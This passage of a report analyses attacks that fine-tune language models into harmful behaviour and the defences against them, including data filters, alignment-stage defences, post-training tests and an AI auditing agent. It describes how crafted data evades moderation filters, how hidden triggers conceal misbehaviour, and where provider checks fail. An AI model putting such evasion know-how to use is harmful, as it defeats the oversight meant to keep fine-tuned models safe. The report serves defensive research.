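which compares the model's probability of the supplied answer $y_i$ with its probability of a stock refusal. Samples with low scores get little weight in the update. Most of the improvement over Booster seems to come from this weighting. On GSM8K the flatness training alone left a harmful score of 13.0, worse than Booster's 9.1, and adding the weights brought it down to 4.4. Further training on refusals brought it to 1.2. Antibody is not the best everywhere, since on AlpacaEval it scored 24.2 and Lisa 11.4, although that comparison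 used a single run.

*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which Tiansheng Huang co-wrote, is harsher about defences that prepare a model before fine-tuning, as Vaccine and Booster do. It calls them "fragile" because a model could still pick up harmful behaviour within a few fine-tuning steps. The criticism is not aimed at methods like Lisa, which act during fine-tuning.

Panacea is a repair the provider applies after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues noticed that adding random noise to the fine-tuned weights could restore safe behaviour, though it made the model somewhat worse at the customer's task. They then replaced the noise with a perturbation optimised to keep the model useful.

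Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OASIS* that the perturbations used by earlier alignment-stage defences often conflict in direction with the gradients of harmful data, and can end up helping the model to learn from it. OASIS makes its perturbations orthogonal to the harmful gradients and concentrates on the layers that matter most for safety. Across four models and the SST2, GSM8K and AG News tasks, it lowered harmful scores by about 60% compared with competing methods. If the argument is right, it might explain how Vaccine could do worse than no defence in the Antibody tests, but that link is a guess.

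All of these comparisons come from people promoting a newer method, who had more reason to tune their own defence than the older ones, so the exact gaps deserve some suspicion. It is safer to believe that Vaccine is the weakest of the three, because Huang's own group also found this on most of its tests.

The methods can also be combined. Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine with Lisa on SST2 and got an average harmful score of 32.9, compared with 46.9 for Vaccine alone and 39.6 for Lisa alone. Combining Vaccine with Booster helped less. In a test with only 500 safety samples, they reported averages of 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for both together.

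*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (University of Louisville, November 2026) tested the second pairing again. The model with both defences produced the least harmful output but refused only 20% of requests, while the model with Booster alone refused 50%. The study used ten prompts and one run per setting, so these rates represent two and five refusals. It also trained only on harmful samples and had no undefended model for comparison. It set Booster's $\lambda$ to 0.001, whereas the Booster paper used 5 by default and found that 0.1 and 1 had hardly any effect, so Booster may have contributed almost nothing to the combination.

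### Would they help against Virus?

Nobody seems to have published a test of Vaccine, Lisa or Booster on Virus data. The final version of the Booster paper cites Virus, but its main experiments use ordinary BeaverTails samples.

The nearest evidence is an experiment in the Lisa paper. Huang and colleagues screened uploads of 5,000 samples with the BeaverTails moderation model, which misses about 7.7% of harmful samples, and fine-tuned on the rest. When 10% of the uploaded samples were harmful, about 39 harmful samples would have passed the filter, and Lisa made almost no difference to the harmful score (34.2 compared with 35.0), probably because there was little damage to prevent. When 80% were harmful, about 300 would have passed, and Lisa lowered the score from 43.2 to 35.5. Lisa can therefore reduce the damage from harmful samples that a filter misses. But the filter missed these samples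 by chance, and Huang and colleagues appear to have used the same moderation model to score the final answers.

There is a reasonable argument that all three should help, though it is an inference and not a result. A defence that never inspects the data gives an attacker nothing to hide from, a point that *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* also makes about its combined method. And in the Virus experiments, 50 altered samples did less damage than 50 unaltered ones, so a defence that copes with the unaltered kind starts with an easier job. (Antibody benefits less from this argument, because its weights depend on how each sample looks to the model.)

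The argument is weakest for Booster, which prepares the model for updates from ordinary harmful samples. Altered samples may push the weights in a somewhat different direction, and no one has measured whether Booster's preparation also works against them. The Virus researchers also had access to the weights of the model they attacked. An attacker with the same access to a defended model could tailor samples to that model, and a test on the existing Virus data would not show how well the defence works against those samples.

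## What fine-tuning services check, and what the finding means for them

The pipeline in the Virus study ends when training ends, but Microsoft and OpenAI also test the finished model before the customer can use it. The study did not include any commercial service, so one can only infer how a model trained on its data would do on these checks.

### Screening the file, then testing the model

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service checks each job twice:

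1. Before training, it screens the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.
2. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the new model and looks for harmful answers in the same categories. If there are too many, the customer cannot deploy the model.

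Microsoft sets the thresholds, does not publish their values and does not let customers change them. Pausing a job does not avoid the second check, because Microsoft releases the paused model only after a safety evaluation.

OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category has its own pass threshold, and failing any category blocks deployment. The guide does not mention screening of the uploaded file, but a developer in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* quotes an OpenAI error message rejecting a file for containing "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies".

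Both companies therefore reject a bad file outright, whereas the Virus pipeline removed the flagged samples and trained on the rest. In the default Virus experiment, Llama Guard 2 flagged 31 of the 50 unaltered harmful samples, so a service that rejects whole files would probably have stopped that job. It would not have stopped a job using the Virus data, because the filter flagged none of it.

The test of the finished model might well have stopped both, but nobody outside these companies can be sure without knowing the thresholds. An attacker can also make a model that misbehaves less openly, as Qi and colleagues did using a hidden trigger.

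The checks also seem to block some legitimate jobs. The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had run the rejected file through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, and the tool flagged nothing. Another developer describes much the same experience in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a third developer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety test even though an earlier one, trained on the same dataset with the same settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Nobody else has inspected these developers' data, so their complaints can't show how often legitimate jobs are blocked, but the third case does look like a fault in the service.

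### An agent that audits the whole job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a more thorough check, which used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, as an auditor. The auditor could read the customer's training data, ask for a summary of the whole dataset, and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, rewrite those requests to suit what it had found in the data, and write and run code. It used these tools in whatever order it chose, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

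The researchers tested the agent on eight adversarial and five benign models, all fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The eight adversarial models, none of which used Virus, had got past the service's defences, which is direct evidence that a commercial provider's checks can fail. The test doesn't show how often they fail, because the researchers included only attacks that had worked.

The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each row below is based on 160 adversarial and 100 benign audits. The columns show the percentage of adversarial audits the agent flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms on 0%, 1% or 5% of benign audits.

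| Tools available | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data, both models, standard benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Data, both models, tailored benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the full set of tools caught 56.2%, more than twice what either the data or the standard benchmark caught alone. The fourth row suggests why. Some of the adversarial models gave harmful answers only to requests of a particular form, and the training data contained clues to that form, so an auditor that had read the data could tell which requests to try.

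The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on one false alarm in 100 benign audits, which is also compatible with a true rate of around 5%. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. However, the researchers deliberately included difficult benign jobs, such as one in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and some of the agent's high scores were arguably fair. The Kashmiri model, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't much use.

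A second version of the system looks more robust. Ten agents audited the same job, then an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. Using only the training data and the two models, it caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

Egler and colleagues put the cost of a simple audit at about $1, compared with $120 for their average fine-tuning job. That audit uses a single agent with those two tools, and it caught only 20.3% at a 1% false positive rate. Ten such audits and an eleventh on top presumably cost $10 or more, which is still less than about a tenth of the price of training.

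Malicious jobs are presumably rare, and this makes even a low false positive rate awkward. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. At the reported rates the agent would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,990. In general, if a share $\pi$ of jobs is malicious, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

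$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.001$, $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, this comes to about 5%, or one flagged job in 19. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, it would be over a third. (If the true false positive rate were 5%, the first provider would wrongly flag about 500 jobs.)

A provider that automatically blocked every flagged job would turn away 100 honest customers to stop six attackers. The agent looks much better as a way to choose jobs for human review, because staff would examine about 106 jobs instead of 10,000. They would still miss four of the ten malicious jobs, and Egler and colleagues say the agent needs more work before deployment. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Sonnet 4, so an audit today might catch more. The researchers failed to distract the agent with misleading training data, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might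 succeed.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, the one researchers have attacked most often. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

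*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting them is cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Neither the quoted passages nor OpenAI's public notices give safety as a reason. Attacks may have made the service less attractive to run, but there is no evidence that they did, and the commercial explanation is plausible by itself.

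Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base models underneath them. For most customers this is not much of a reprieve. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both shut down on January 14, 2027, and their fine-tuned versions go with them. A customer who trained GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would have about a week to use the result. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano had an even earlier shutdown date, October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. (OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.)

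The retirements will also remove any harmful fine-tuned models that passed OpenAI's checks, at least from its ordinary service. Honest customers can take their training data to another provider, but the earlier safety result won't apply there, because the same data can affect a different base model differently. Someone has to test the new model from scratch.

### Where customers can still fine-tune

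Microsoft will support some of the same models for longer than OpenAI. Under its published retirement schedule, its existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and run the resulting models until October 14, nine months after OpenAI turns off its own versions. In May 2026 Microsoft also announced "gated" general availability of reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, for GPT-5. Microsoft also hosts fine-tuning of open models, such as Ministral 3B from the French company Mistral. Its description of the two safety checks names only OpenAI models, so it is unclear whether the checks also cover the open ones.

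Google Cloud offers three kinds of tuning for its Gemini models: on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement. Its overview doesn't mention any safety screening of the data or the tuned model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes an evaluation after training, but it is optional and the customer chooses what it measures. The sample code, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, measures fluency. Google may well run checks it doesn't document, since OpenAI's guide doesn't mention file screening either.

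Google Cloud does document that it monitors models in use. If automated classifiers detect suspected abuse, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have employees read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, although stricter rules apply to some of the most advanced models.

Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers fine-tune Amazon's own Nova models, according to HKU SPACE's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*. In May 2026, Sawers reported that customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude there. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers both users' inputs and the model's outputs. For customised Nova models on Amazon's SageMaker service, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes fully automated classifiers, with no human access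 to the inputs or outputs.

Monitoring of this kind checks the requests an attacker actually sends to a fine-tuned model, whereas anyone testing the model before deployment has to guess how those requests will be phrased. However, the model may already have answered by the time monitoring detects a harmful request.

### Open-weight models

All of these checks depend on the provider holding the weights. Customers cannot download a model they fine-tune for Microsoft's serverless hosting, for example, so Microsoft can keep monitoring it or switch it off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own hardware uploads no file for a filter to screen, and no provider tests or monitors the result. They don't need Virus, because they can train on openly harmful data, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2.

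Before releasing the weights, a developer can make them somewhat more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, as alignment-stage defences such as Vaccine and Booster try to do. But those defences assume that the provider chooses the training method and settings. Someone who has the weights can train for longer, try other settings and start again from the original copy whenever an attempt fails. Booster's protection weakened a good deal when the fine-tuning dataset grew, so it probably would not withstand such repeated attempts.

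How much a provider's checks achieve therefore depends on which model it hosts. If the model is much more capable than any that people can download, the checks keep attackers from getting a dangerous model they couldn't get elsewhere. If it is an open model, such as Llama 3.1, which Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers, a determined attacker can fine-tune a downloaded copy instead and loses only some convenience. The checks still help customers who uploaded harmful data by accident, and they keep the provider from hosting the resulting model.

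### Choices for a provider

The most obvious conclusion from Virus is that providers should keep the filter, which removed most of the damage from crude data, but stop treating a clean result as proof that the data is safe. They therefore also need to test the model after training. Egler and colleagues' results suggest that this test should draw on the customer's data. Replacing the standard benchmark with a tailored one, with the other tools unchanged, raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7%. Microsoft says that it tests fine-tuned models in the same way as base models, and OpenAI uses the same 13 categories for everyone. Neither company describes tailoring the questions to the upload. A provider that already holds the data and the model could add a tailored test with fairly little extra work.

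Defences inside the model, such as Booster or Lisa, could add another layer, as could monitoring. But multiplying the layers' miss rates could understate how many attacks get past all of them. Two checks that each miss half of all attacks would together miss a quarter only if their failures were unrelated, and data that gets past one check of the training file will often get past another.

Vetting customers changes who uploads data, and it also makes expensive checks more efficient. Suppose that 8 of the 10 malicious jobs in the earlier example came from 1,000 jobs by new, unverified accounts. Auditing only those 1,000 jobs would catch between 4 and 5 malicious ones with about 10 false alarms, while auditing every job would catch 6 with 100 false alarms. Reputable companies can still upload harmful text by mistake, so their jobs would still need the ordinary checks.

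A provider can also keep its most capable models out of fine-tuning, or let only selected customers fine-tune them. If fine-tuning mainly uncovers what a model can already do, as Qi and colleagues thought, then there is less to uncover in a weaker model. According to its current guide, OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family, which is well behind its newest models, although it doesn't present this as a safety measure. The drawback is that customers with demanding tasks get a worse model, and some of them will go to a competitor or download an open model.

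False alarms waste honest customers' time and money. One developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complains that they prepared a dataset carefully and the service blocked it a month later. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run if the model then fails its safety test, which is fair to the customer but leaves Microsoft to pay for the computing. It would also help if services told customers more than the name of a category and let them appeal to a person.

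The loss of privacy from auditing is harder to offset. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces and keeps only the verdict on whether a customer may deploy the model. An auditing agent has to read individual training samples, which could include medical notes or legal correspondence, and employees reviewing the jobs it flags would see some of them. If the auditor were another company's model, as when Claude audited models trained at OpenAI, the data might leave the provider. A hospital might reasonably accept an automated filter but refuse an audit, and the provider would then have to decide whether to train the hospital's model without one.
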